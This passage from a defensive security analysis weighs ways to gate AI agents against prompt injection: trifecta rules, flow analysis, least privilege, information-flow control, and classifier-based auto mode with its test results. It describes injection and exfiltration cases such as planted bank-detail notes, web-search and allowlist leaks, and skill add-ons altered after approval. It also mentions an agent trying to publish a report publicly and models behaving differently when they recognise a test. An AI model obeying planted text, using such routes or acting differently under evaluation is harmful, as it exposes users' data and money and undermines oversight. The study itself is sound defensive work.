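The team check adds the routes that text can take. There is a link from agent x to agent y if x can send y a message, or if x writes to a tool that y reads. Starting from the agents that hold U and following the links gives R(U), the set of agents that untrusted text can reach. R(P) is the corresponding set for private data. F(a) is the set of functions that agent a can call. The team breaks the rule if

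∃ a ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P) such that F(a) carries C.

The condition is that untrusted text and private data can both reach some agent that can change state or send something out. Four of the five agents meet this condition.

| Agent | What it can use | Labels | Alone | In the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Supplier inbox | U | Passes | Passes |
| Invoice | Company records, ledger | P, C | Passes | Fails |
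| Coordinator | Bank status, list of payees, ledger, control over other agents | P, C | Passes | Fails |
| Approval | Company records, payment approval, ledger | P, C | Passes | Fails |
| Payment | Bank status, payments, ledger | P, C | Passes | Fails |

The email agent's reports carry text from emails to the invoice agent, which can pass it on to the coordinator. The approval and payment agents are also exposed to this text because they can read the invoice agent's notes in the ledger, a shared record of who did what. A reviewer might easily think of the ledger as a safeguard and not notice that planted text can spread through it.

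Whether each of the four agents passes the test on its own depends on what counts as untrusted input. Willison's broad definition covers an email forwarded by another agent, so a reviewer who applied it strictly would stop the same four agents. But the reviewer would first have to know where each agent's text comes from, which isn't in the agent's own list of tools.

Alhindi tested the prediction with an email that appeared to come from a supplier's usual address. It contained a genuine invoice and a planted note asking to change the supplier's bank details. The inbox also held two genuine invoices from other suppliers. The user asked the coordinator to process the inbox, and the team repeated this 40 times, starting from scratch each time.

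The note reached the coordinator in 23 of the 40 runs. In 7 runs the coordinator changed the supplier's account in the bank's payee list, and in one of those it also replaced the accounts of the two honest suppliers. No money went to the attacker during the test, because the invoices had already been approved with the old account details. The next payment to those suppliers would have gone to the wrong account.

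The fix was to replace the email agent with a parser, a simple program with no language model. The parser extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email and discards everything else. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. Zero failures in 40 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%, but the design gives a stronger reason for confidence because the parser has no way to pass the note on.

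A parser works here because the team needs only a few fixed fields. It would not help an agent that has to summarise a customer's complaint, because that agent needs the text itself. For such cases, Alhindi suggests removing the exposed agents' private data, their ability to act, or the links that expose them. These are much the same remedies as in the Rule of Two, applied to the team. The parser also does not check whether the invoice is accurate, so a supplier could still enter a false total, which the invoice agent would have to catch by comparing it with the order.

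The experiment tested one attack email on one team of agents, which the researcher had designed. All the agents used gpt-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, so current models might obey the note less often. The check also works only for teams whose members and links are fixed in advance, which excludes agents that create other agents as they work. The prototype ran on emulated hardware, in a configuration that the seL4 proofs do not cover.

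### Least privilege as an alternative gate

Least privilege, which Meta tells developers to apply alongside its rule, could also serve as a gate by itself. The reviewer would check whether the task needs each tool, and refuse deployment until the owner removed any it doesn't need. Unlike a three-property test, this gate would fail an agent with two properties and a dozen unnecessary tools, and pass one that needed all three properties for its task.

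This gate could prevent attacks like the GitHub one. As Alhindi explains, the agent's access token covered every repository its user had, although an agent that reads public discussions doesn't need access to private code.

In the same study, Alhindi measured the effect of least privilege using AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks in simulated workplaces and plants instructions in the data they read. Alhindi used the banking and Slack workplaces, with 249 attack cases and 37 tasks without an attack, and ran everything three times. The agent could use every function in one configuration, while in the other seL4 permitted only the functions the task needed. The model was given the full list of functions in both, so it could still try to use a forbidden one.

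Restricting which functions the agent could call reduced the attack success rate from 48% to 7%. During the attacks, the model attempted 2,095 calls to functions it was not allowed to use, and the kernel refused all of them. Moving the agent onto seL4 without restricting it had made little difference, lowering the rate only from 52% on the ordinary version of the benchmark to 48%.

Every attack that still succeeded used only functions that the task needed. About half used the payment function, which the agent had been given to pay a bill, and sent the money to a different recipient. Least privilege still allows some of the most valuable attacks, because permission to make payments does not specify who should receive them. A three-property test would have stopped many of these agents or required supervision for them.

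The 7% also depends partly on the model failing to carry out attacks. Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker needed, which represents an attacker in full control of the agent. The restrictions blocked 181 (73%) of the 248 attacks that worked without them, and the other 67 succeeded. This result is more relevant than the 7% for an organisation that plans for the worst case, as David C of the National Cyber Security Centre advises.

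Restricting the agent may also have made it less useful. Without an attack, it completed 58% of its tasks, compared with 68% when unrestricted. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, a real loss of that size could easily go undetected. The permissions were also a best case, because they came from the benchmark's own solution to each task. Someone who has to grant permissions before knowing the task would probably grant more, and more attacks might then succeed.

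*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why it is hard to avoid giving an agent more permissions than it needs. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent gets a new task in ordinary language with each request, and the task may change as the work proceeds. Software would have to translate each request into exact permissions, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do this. The paper examines 11 real attacks on agents and links just over half to excessive privilege, but all 11 to insecure flows of information.

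### Tracking where data came from

A system can catch a redirected payment if it tracks whether the recipient's details came from an untrusted email. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, does this for every value. As Alhindi describes it, a trusted model writes a plan from the user's request alone, before reading any outside material, and separate software carries out the plan while tracking where each value came from. The software can block a payment to an account number from an email but allow the same payment to an account the user supplied. The agent has the same properties in both cases, so a list of those properties can't be used to distinguish them.

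*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the restrictions of both. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

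Before each tool call, software outside the model checks the labels against two rules. The agent may take an action with consequences only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it. The agent may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The first rule applies even when no private data is involved, so it covers the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state, which Willison had objected to in Meta's diagram.

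These rules would block most useful work by an ordinary agent, because a single untrusted email makes everything that follows untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data from the main model. Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. The software stores the emails where the main model cannot see them. A second model, which has no tools, reads them and can answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the second model puts the details into a fixed form, and the main model passes the form to the calendar without reading it. An attacker could still cause a false entry, but the email has little opportunity to influence what the main model does next.

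*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this two-model arrangement, which CaMeL and FIDES share, to Willison's 2023 proposal. Willison, who also originated the lethal trifecta, thus contributed to its main technical alternative. His hard stop is for people who connect ready-made tools and cannot rebuild an agent this way.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all four AgentDojo workplaces with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent without FIDES's rules, but never against FIDES or the ordinary agent with the rules switched on, so the security came from the rules. Hiding data made FIDES more useful under those rules. Averaged over the four workplaces, the ordinary agent completed 84% of its tasks without the rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. With o1, a stronger model of the time, FIDES's lead under the rules grew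 from 8 to 16 points.

These models are old, and the trend suggests that newer ones would lose less. Some losses will remain because some banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the first rule prevents. The labels were also unusually accurate because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if the benchmark placed an attack there, whereas a company does not know in advance where attackers will write. FIDES also does not stop an email from producing a misleading summary, or an observer from learning something from the order of the agent's tool calls.

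### The reply from the hard-stop side

Supporters of the hard stop can reply that flow analysis needs a complete map of the system and a mechanism that keeps agents to the routes on it. If the map omits one shared folder, the analysis may approve a team of agents that is open to attack. The seL4 team had such a map because the kernel enforced the same files that the check used. Alhindi notes that in most deployments the permissions are scattered across access tokens, files, network rules and program code. The study likewise objects that nothing enforces the configuration that toxic flow analysis and both three-property tests examine.

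Many organisations lack even a list of their agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 21% keep a registry that is updated in real time, and another 32% rely on records that are updated less often. In a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in April, 82% of enterprises had agents they did not know about. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* found that 47% of security chiefs were confident they could identify all their agents, and 46% that they could control what the agents interact with. These results point the same way, although Okta and Strata, which commissioned the registry survey, both sell software for managing identities and access and so have a commercial interest in the problem.

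An incomplete inventory also weakens a gate that checks one agent at a time, because an unknown agent never goes through it. The damage is more limited, though, because the reviewer can still judge a self-contained agent from its own configuration. A flow analysis of a team may be wrong about every member if one link is missing.

Data tracking has also been slow to reach commercial products. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026. None let users label data as trusted or untrusted, while 16 let them limit the agent's access, for example to certain folders or networks. The researchers think labels fit poorly with how people understand their data.

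That count is already out of date in one respect. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on May 20 that FIDES was available in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes that also work with its GitHub coding assistant and MCP. Developers can now get the enforcement ready-made, but they still have to decide which data to trust and which actions need protection.

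Even a complete map does not prevent label creep, in which more and more data becomes restricted as labels spread from agent to agent. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates this for teams with different layouts, using thousands of artificial tasks and no language model. Its rough measure of lost usefulness is the share of tool calls that carried a sensitive label. Teams whose agents could all talk directly did best, because data did not have to pass through other agents. For tasks with four sensitive calls, the share was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central coordinator than in the ideal layout.

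Each direct link is also another route to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, and twenty have 190. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also helped, but no layout prevented the loss completely. Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need ways to remove labels safely. Someone then has to decide when restricted data has become harmless, and a wrong decision would reopen the route.

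Without a map, a supporter of the hard stop can still treat all text from other agents as untrusted. In the accounts-payable example, this rule would correctly stop the four exposed agents, but it would also stop the same agents in the repaired team, where the planted note reached none of them. The firm would lose a working system, or have to supervise it, because the reviewer could not see what the parser had changed.

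## The case for judging agents by how they withstand attack

The firm could also settle the question by attacking the repaired team and measuring how often the attacks succeed. On this view, a gate should depend on that success rate, because two agents with the same tools and permissions can differ greatly in how hard they are to exploit. A fixed rule ignores that difference, so it forbids some useful agents that attackers would rarely control.

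### What a fixed rule ignores

Models differ widely in how well they resist attack. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

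Coding agents illustrate the drawback of a fixed rule. Claude Code reads web pages and other people's software, can access its user's private code, and can send data over the network. It therefore fails Willison's test, and Meta's rule would allow it only under supervision. By default, it used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes two ways to avoid the constant requests. Users could run the agent in a sandbox, which is safe but needs new configuration for each capability, or switch off the checks, which is unsafe in most situations.

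Auto mode is meant to avoid both drawbacks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who use it submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. Those customers chose to use the mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of customer that chooses it.

### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode checks an agent's work at two points. When the agent fetches a web page, a file or a tool's output, a probe scans the content for attempts to take over the agent. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the context window before the model reads the content. Before each tool call, a classifier decides whether to allow the action. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and for those that do not match what the user asked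 for.

After a refusal, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns to manual approval. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

The classifier can use details that a configuration gate cannot. A reviewer with a three-property checklist would know only that an agent can upload files. The classifier also checks who can see the destination, because uploading code to a team's private repository is routine but uploading it to a public one is a leak. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

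Unlike the fixed rules of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, this protection depends on a classifier's judgment, which can be wrong. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7%. Apollo had built the attacks to find weaknesses, so Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. The 7% figure is also not the chance that a prompt injection succeeds, since the attack would first have to get past the model.

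Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. In October, it announced that it would extend the mode to most Claude apps. This is the clearest case so far of a developer relaxing supervision because of test results. According to Willison, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta".

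### The evaluation behind the claim

That remark referred to a test by Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 prompt-injection scenarios and kept them from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not tune its defences to them. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as the theft of sensitive data or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, in versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that were current in July.

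Each model faced 720 attempts (ten runs of 72 scenarios), so the three Claude models together faced 2,160. The published percentages confirm that 720 is the count for each model, not the total. One OpenAI configuration has a rate of 19.03%, which is 137 out of 720. No whole number out of 240, a third of 720, gives that rate.

| Model | Permission setting | Success rate | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
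| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Recent Claude models | No checks | 0.09% on average | About 2 of 2,160, if these are the same three models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex Full Access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The results are much stronger evidence about the Claude models than about auto mode. Even without any checks, attackers succeeded only about twice, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent, and the drop to zero could easily be chance. In Codex, by contrast, the automatic review prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

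The comparison between companies has some weaknesses. Trajectory Labs gave all the models its own browser tools, which lack the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published. The attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the comparison. They were therefore new to all the tested models, but nobody had adapted them to any of those models or to auto mode.

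### What zero successes can show

A run of failures puts a ceiling on the success rate. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. With 720 attempts, the upper bound is 3/720, or about 0.4%, and the true rate could be far lower.

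The calculation treats every attempt as independent, but the ten runs of a scenario share a task and presumably an attack, so an attack that fails once will probably fail again. In the extreme case, where all ten runs of a scenario end the same way, Trajectory Labs had only 72 independent results. The bound is then 3/72, or about 4%, and it applies to the share of scenarios in which an attack would work.

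Older results suggest that successful attacks cluster. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a Gray Swan test of the model in November 2025 found success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The actual rate rose more slowly, evidently because some cases failed quickly while others withstood repeated attacks.

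For cases between the two extremes, a standard correction is to divide the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ were 0.5, the 720 attempts would count as about 131 independent ones, and the bound would be 2.3%. The correlation between Trajectory Labs' runs is unknown and cannot be estimated from a record with no successes. Combining the three Claude models lowers the bound per attempt to 0.14%, but this helps little because there are still only 72 scenarios.

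An agent can look very different depending on whether successful attacks are counted per attempt or per scenario. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted, or 35%. The rate per attempt is useful to a company that expects a few unsophisticated attacks. A company facing a persistent attacker needs to know how many of its agent's tasks can be exploited at all, which requires testing many scenarios. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of scenarios are exploitable, it would have to test about 300 and find no working attack in any of them.

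Neither bound covers types of attack that Trajectory Labs did not test. The rule of three applies only to cases sampled in the same way as the tested ones, and real attackers do not choose their methods from a tester's collection.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The record of earlier defences supports Willison's request for independent confirmation. The strongest evidence is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations.

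The study tested 12 defences of four kinds: special instructions to the model, extra training, filters, and checks that an attacker is assumed not to know about. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, others to stop users from getting harmful answers from a model. For each defence, the researchers chose the method of attack they thought most likely to work and let it improve through repeated trials. They assumed, as security researchers normally do, that the attacker knew how the defence worked and had plenty of computing power.

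These adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences. Against two defences that rely on instructions, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95%. Against a specially trained model, it rose from 2% to 96%. On a subset of the cases, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in the study's public competition collectively succeeded in every case.

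Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence never proves it robust. A good test therefore tries as hard as possible to break the defence. They also found that adding more filters did not solve the problem, although filters still help against unsophisticated attacks. This finding is relevant to auto mode because Anthropic describes its probes and classifier as two layers that an attacker would have to defeat independently.

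The study does not show that auto mode would fail in the same way. It tested older defences on older models, and its success rates came from different benchmarks, so they cannot be compared with each other or with Anthropic's. Carlini contributed to Anthropic's August article, so the company knew about the problem. But Anthropic's headline result still came from attacks that nobody had adapted to the models under test.

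An attack's success on one model can be a poor guide to its success on another. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on different models and found that attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weak model, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models in the competition. The attacks in Trajectory Labs' test were developed on a fairly recent Claude model, so they were probably harder to resist than attacks developed on a weak model and easier to resist than attacks developed on the newest ones.

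### Results on newer models

Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September and has since replaced with Fable 5.2, did very well on Gray Swan's benchmark. The benchmark has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models. The Claude models ran without their special protections against prompt injection.

| Attempts allowed | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
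|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| 15 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 6.5% |

These rates are far below those for Opus 4.5 a year earlier, although the two benchmarks differ. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when it was operating a computer screen, where the success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding.

The rates also depend on how new the attacks are. When Anthropic released Opus 5, its rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. By September, when the published results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the same model's rate was 4.8%. The Decoder's headline referred to another test, in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a weakness in up to 2.3% of such scenarios.

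A harder test gave much worse results. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, then ran it against newer models on the same scenarios. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, or 8,000 in all. The results below are for models that reason before they answer, with and without the probes that auto mode uses.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
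|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The probes reduce the number of successful attempts much more than the number of scenarios with a weakness. With probes, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in about 31 of 8,000 attempts, but those successes broke more than a quarter of the scenarios.

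The ranking of the models also changes. Fable 5.1 was more resistant than Opus 5 on the benchmark but much less resistant in this coding test. Its attack success rate for a single attempt in this test was about 30 times its rate for 15 attempts at the benchmark's coding scenarios. An organisation that approved models below some fixed attack success rate could therefore approve or reject Fable 5.1, depending on which of Gray Swan's two tests it used.

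Anthropic describes the conditions of the harder test as deliberately permissive. A real attacker rarely knows the exact task in advance, and 200 attempts might well attract attention. The test also ran without auto mode's classifier, which might have stopped some of the harmful actions. But Anthropic warns in the same document that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

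Basing a gate on such figures raises two practical problems. First, the figures are scarce. When VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures, only one had published how attack success rates rise with repeated attempts. Second, a model may recognise that it is being tested. In alignment audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its generation with Fable 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. These were not prompt-injection tests, and cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If a model is more suspicious of outside text during a test, its measured resistance will be too high.

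### Attacks outside the test

Less than three weeks after Anthropic published its article, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. When a user asked the agent to summarise a web page, it could end up running an attacker's code on the user's computer. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reported that the attack had a success rate of up to 80% and that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed.

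Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attack succeeded in three of five runs of its main version, and in three of five and four of five runs of two other versions. These samples are very small, and three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Rehberger also built the attack to succeed, so the rate does not describe attacks in general. But an attacker needs only one reliable attack, and even 15% is far above the 0.4% ceiling from the Trajectory Labs test.

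The two results are consistent, because Trajectory Labs tested for prompt injection and this attack was outside that category. Willison (2026) accepted a reader's point that it was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the website. Instead, the files the model had downloaded made its own code behave unexpectedly. In a few runs, Claude detected the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

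*Exploit Brief*, from the research organisation AI Now Institute, reports that planted text (a prompt injection) could lead Claude Code in auto mode, or Codex in auto-review, to run an attacker's code while checking outside software for security flaws. The affected models included Sonnet 5, which had no failures in Trajectory Labs' test and the fewest in Gray Swan's coding test.

Rehberger and Willison recommend running unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restricting their outbound connections, and keeping credentials out of their reach. These configuration changes limit the damage from attacks that nobody has thought to test.

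### Whether a small failure rate is acceptable

Both sides could accept every figure above and still disagree. Supporters of measured resistance treat a successful attack as one risk among many. Ordinary software also has flaws, and companies use it when the expected loss is small compared with the benefit. Supporters can add that strict rules are risky too, because people get around them. Anthropic says the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. Anthropic also found that auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did.

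Supporters of a hard stop reply that an expected loss only makes sense if something other than the attacker sets how often attacks happen. Suppose an attack works on one agent in a thousand. That may be a small risk for the owner of a single agent, but an attacker who doesn't care whose data they steal can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts against one company may expose the attacker, as Anthropic notes, but attempts spread over many companies are less likely to.

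The attacker can also choose the method. A measured success rate depends on both the agent and the attacks the testers used, and it can change overnight when someone finds a better attack. The owner may not learn of the change until after a theft. The defences that Nasr and colleagues tested failed so completely that Willison did not expect reliable ones soon.

How much this matters depends on what an attacker could gain. If an agent works on public code and its owner can undo whatever it does, even a 1% attack success rate may be tolerable. If one successful attack could expose every customer's records, 0.1% may be too high, and no practical number of test scenarios could establish that the true rate is low enough. Anthropic similarly says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live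 systems.

A hard stop avoids the need to estimate a success rate. But it protects the data only if the agent lacks one of the three properties, and someone has to verify that before deployment.

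## Whether reviewers can tell which properties an agent has

A three-property test is especially vulnerable to a reviewer wrongly answering "no". Any one such mistake lets through an exploitable agent, one that has all three properties, whereas a reviewer can wrongly stop an agent with two properties only by answering "yes" to the question about the third.

Suppose a reviewer answers each question correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent. The reviewer will wrongly approve 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of the agents that have all three properties, but will wrongly stop only 0.05 × 0.95², or about 4.5%, of those that have exactly two. Real errors are less random than this because they tend to occur where a definition is unclear, and the definitions of all three properties are unclear in places.

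### Who counts as a trusted source

Meta's Email-Bot can satisfy the Rule of Two by reading mail only from trustworthy senders. A filter can check which account sent a message, but the risk depends on who wrote the text. A trusted account can send someone else's text if an attacker takes over a colleague's mailbox or the colleague innocently forwards a stranger's message.

An agent may also fail to notice that a sender is fake. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes a test by Itay Yashar of the security company Varonis. Yashar gave an email agent an inbox containing made-up credentials and customer records, then ran four simulated phishing attacks, which use messages that pose as trustworthy. The agent leaked access keys and customer data. If a company relies on the agent to recognise trusted senders, the reviewer should still count the agent's incoming mail as untrusted.

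Text from strangers can also be stored in a company's own systems, where it looks like internal data. Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, answers questions about sales leads in the customer database. Willison explained in September 2025 that some of those leads come from a public web form, so anyone can write text that the agent will later read. A reviewer who saw only "customer database" on the list of tools could easily answer "no" when asked whether the agent reads untrusted input.

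Commands that seem to come from the user may come from elsewhere. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported on research into Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The extension waited for a click before starting one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that the user had made the click, so any other extension in the same browser could start a task. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high severity, and critical if the user had told Claude to act without asking. A reviewer would have had to know about every other extension in the browser to answer correctly.

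### Private data that nobody connected

Reviewers may overlook private data in an agent's memory because they naturally look in the mailboxes, folders and databases that someone has connected to the agent. An ordinary Claude chat may have none of these, but its memory can hold details from the user's past conversations. In July 2026 Willison discussed an attack by the researcher Ayush Paul that used a web page to extract a user's name, home city and employer from this memory. Willison counts the memory as private data.

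An assistant's memory also grows. An assistant that holds no private information on the day of the review may hold a good deal about its user a month later, even if its tools and permissions stay the same.

Reviewers can also overlook credentials. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program, commonly hold access keys for several services in one place. A coding agent that isn't connected to the customer database may therefore still be able to read the password for it.

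A restriction can also apply to one tool but not another. By default, Google's coding product Antigravity did not open files that a project's settings excluded, and those files often contain credentials. The security company PromptArmor found that the agent could still read them with a different tool. The claim that Antigravity would not open excluded files was therefore true only of its file reader. In such cases, Willison advises assuming that credentials may leak and giving coding agents only those for test accounts with strict spending limits. The answer is then still "yes", but an attacker would gain less.

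### Outbound channels that look like something else

Any web request can carry data, because the address is text that the receiving site can record. A tool that reads the web can therefore also send data to it.

The workspace product Notion had this problem when it released agents in September 2025. The agents' web search tool accepted complete web addresses as well as search terms, and the researcher Abi Raghuram showed that an attacker could use this, through a malicious document, to extract a team's client data. On a list of tools, "web search" looks like a source of untrusted input, so a reviewer might never consider that it can also send data out. Willison suggested that Notion could close this route by limiting the tool to search terms.

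An agent can communicate externally without sending anything itself. It writes an answer containing an image or link, and the user's browser or mail program makes the request. A reviewer who checks only the agent's network permissions will miss this, which is why Willison's definition of external communication includes images and links.

### Restrictions that were wider than they looked

Vendors know about these routes and have tried to restrict them. Researchers have nevertheless found ways around the restrictions, including in these four products that Willison discussed between September 2025 and July 2026:

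- Salesforce had limited the sites from which Agentforce could load images, but the list included a domain whose registration had expired, so Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted sites.
- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, could by default connect only to listed domains, but one of these was a shared service where an attacker could have an account too.
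- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox, but opening one of those messages could trigger requests to outside sites.
- Claude's web-fetch tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user or a search had supplied, but it also followed links in pages it had already opened, until Anthropic removed that ability.

Willison reported how Salesforce and Anthropic fixed the gaps in Agentforce and the web-fetch tool, but did not describe fixes for the two Cowork products.

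In each case, the outbound restriction allowed more than its designers believed. A reviewer who asked whether outbound connections were restricted would have received a truthful "yes" and probably recorded that the agent had no outbound channel. To find the error, the reviewer would have had to ask who could receive data through each route that remained open.

The web-fetch tool had a fixed rule designed to prevent data theft, which had impressed Willison, so the vendors had not simply been careless. Meta recommends almost the same rule for its hypothetical travel assistant. But the tool was also allowed to follow links from pages that might be hostile, and that one extra permission defeated the rule. The tool would fit the same one-line description on a form with or without that permission. If specialists can overlook such a difference in their own product, someone who spends an hour on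 a questionnaire is unlikely to notice it.

An allowlist has a similar weakness, because it usually names whole domains, while the risk depends on who can read the data sent to them. A large, legitimate online service may also host attackers' accounts. Antigravity's default allowlist, for example, included a public site where anyone could collect incoming data.

All four errors concerned the outbound channel, but Willison's collection is about data theft, so it contains cases in which data got out. The errors therefore do not show that reviewers judge the other two properties more accurately. The cases also do not give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many similar restrictions have held, or how many have failed without anyone reporting it.

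Agentforce also shows that an answer can become wrong without anyone editing the agent. The domain on its list presumably belonged to a trusted owner when Salesforce added it. The risk arose later, when the registration lapsed and anyone could register the domain.

### Add-ons that change after approval

Agents now depend on a lot of material that other people can change. An important example is Agent Skills, a format for add-ons that Anthropic introduced in October 2025. Each add-on is a folder containing a file of instructions in ordinary language, and sometimes scripts and reference material. The agent loads the instructions when they seem relevant to a task. According to Li and colleagues, several dozen agent products have adopted the format, and marketplaces offer hundreds of thousands of add-ons. The major marketplaces do not require a security review before publication.

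In June 2026, Air Security (AIR) demonstrated that an add-on's behavior can change after people have approved it. The company published an add-on that offered to build web pages for people without technical training. The add-on's own files were harmless, but they referred the agent to outside documentation that Air Security controlled. Once enough people had installed the add-on, the company changed the documentation so that the agent would run a script, which only collected the user's email address.

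The Hacker News (2026) reported that every security scanner Air Security tried had marked the add-on safe. The maintainers of a well-known public collection had also accepted it after a few days, which gave it credibility. Air Security says the add-on reached more than 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. That number comes only from the company, which was launching its own managed marketplace for add-ons. The weakness in the scanners is better supported, because the security company Trail of Bits had independently got past several of them three weeks earlier.

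The scanners had examined the files in the package, and those files never changed. Air Security also scanned 142,836 published add-ons and found that 17,822 (12.5%) relied on untrusted outside sources for instructions. Those add-ons had 6.7 million installations in total. An agent with five add-ons picked at random from the full collection would have about a 49% chance of including at least one of these, and an agent with ten would have about a 74% chance. People do not pick at random, but the figures illustrate how quickly exposure grows as an agent gains add-ons.

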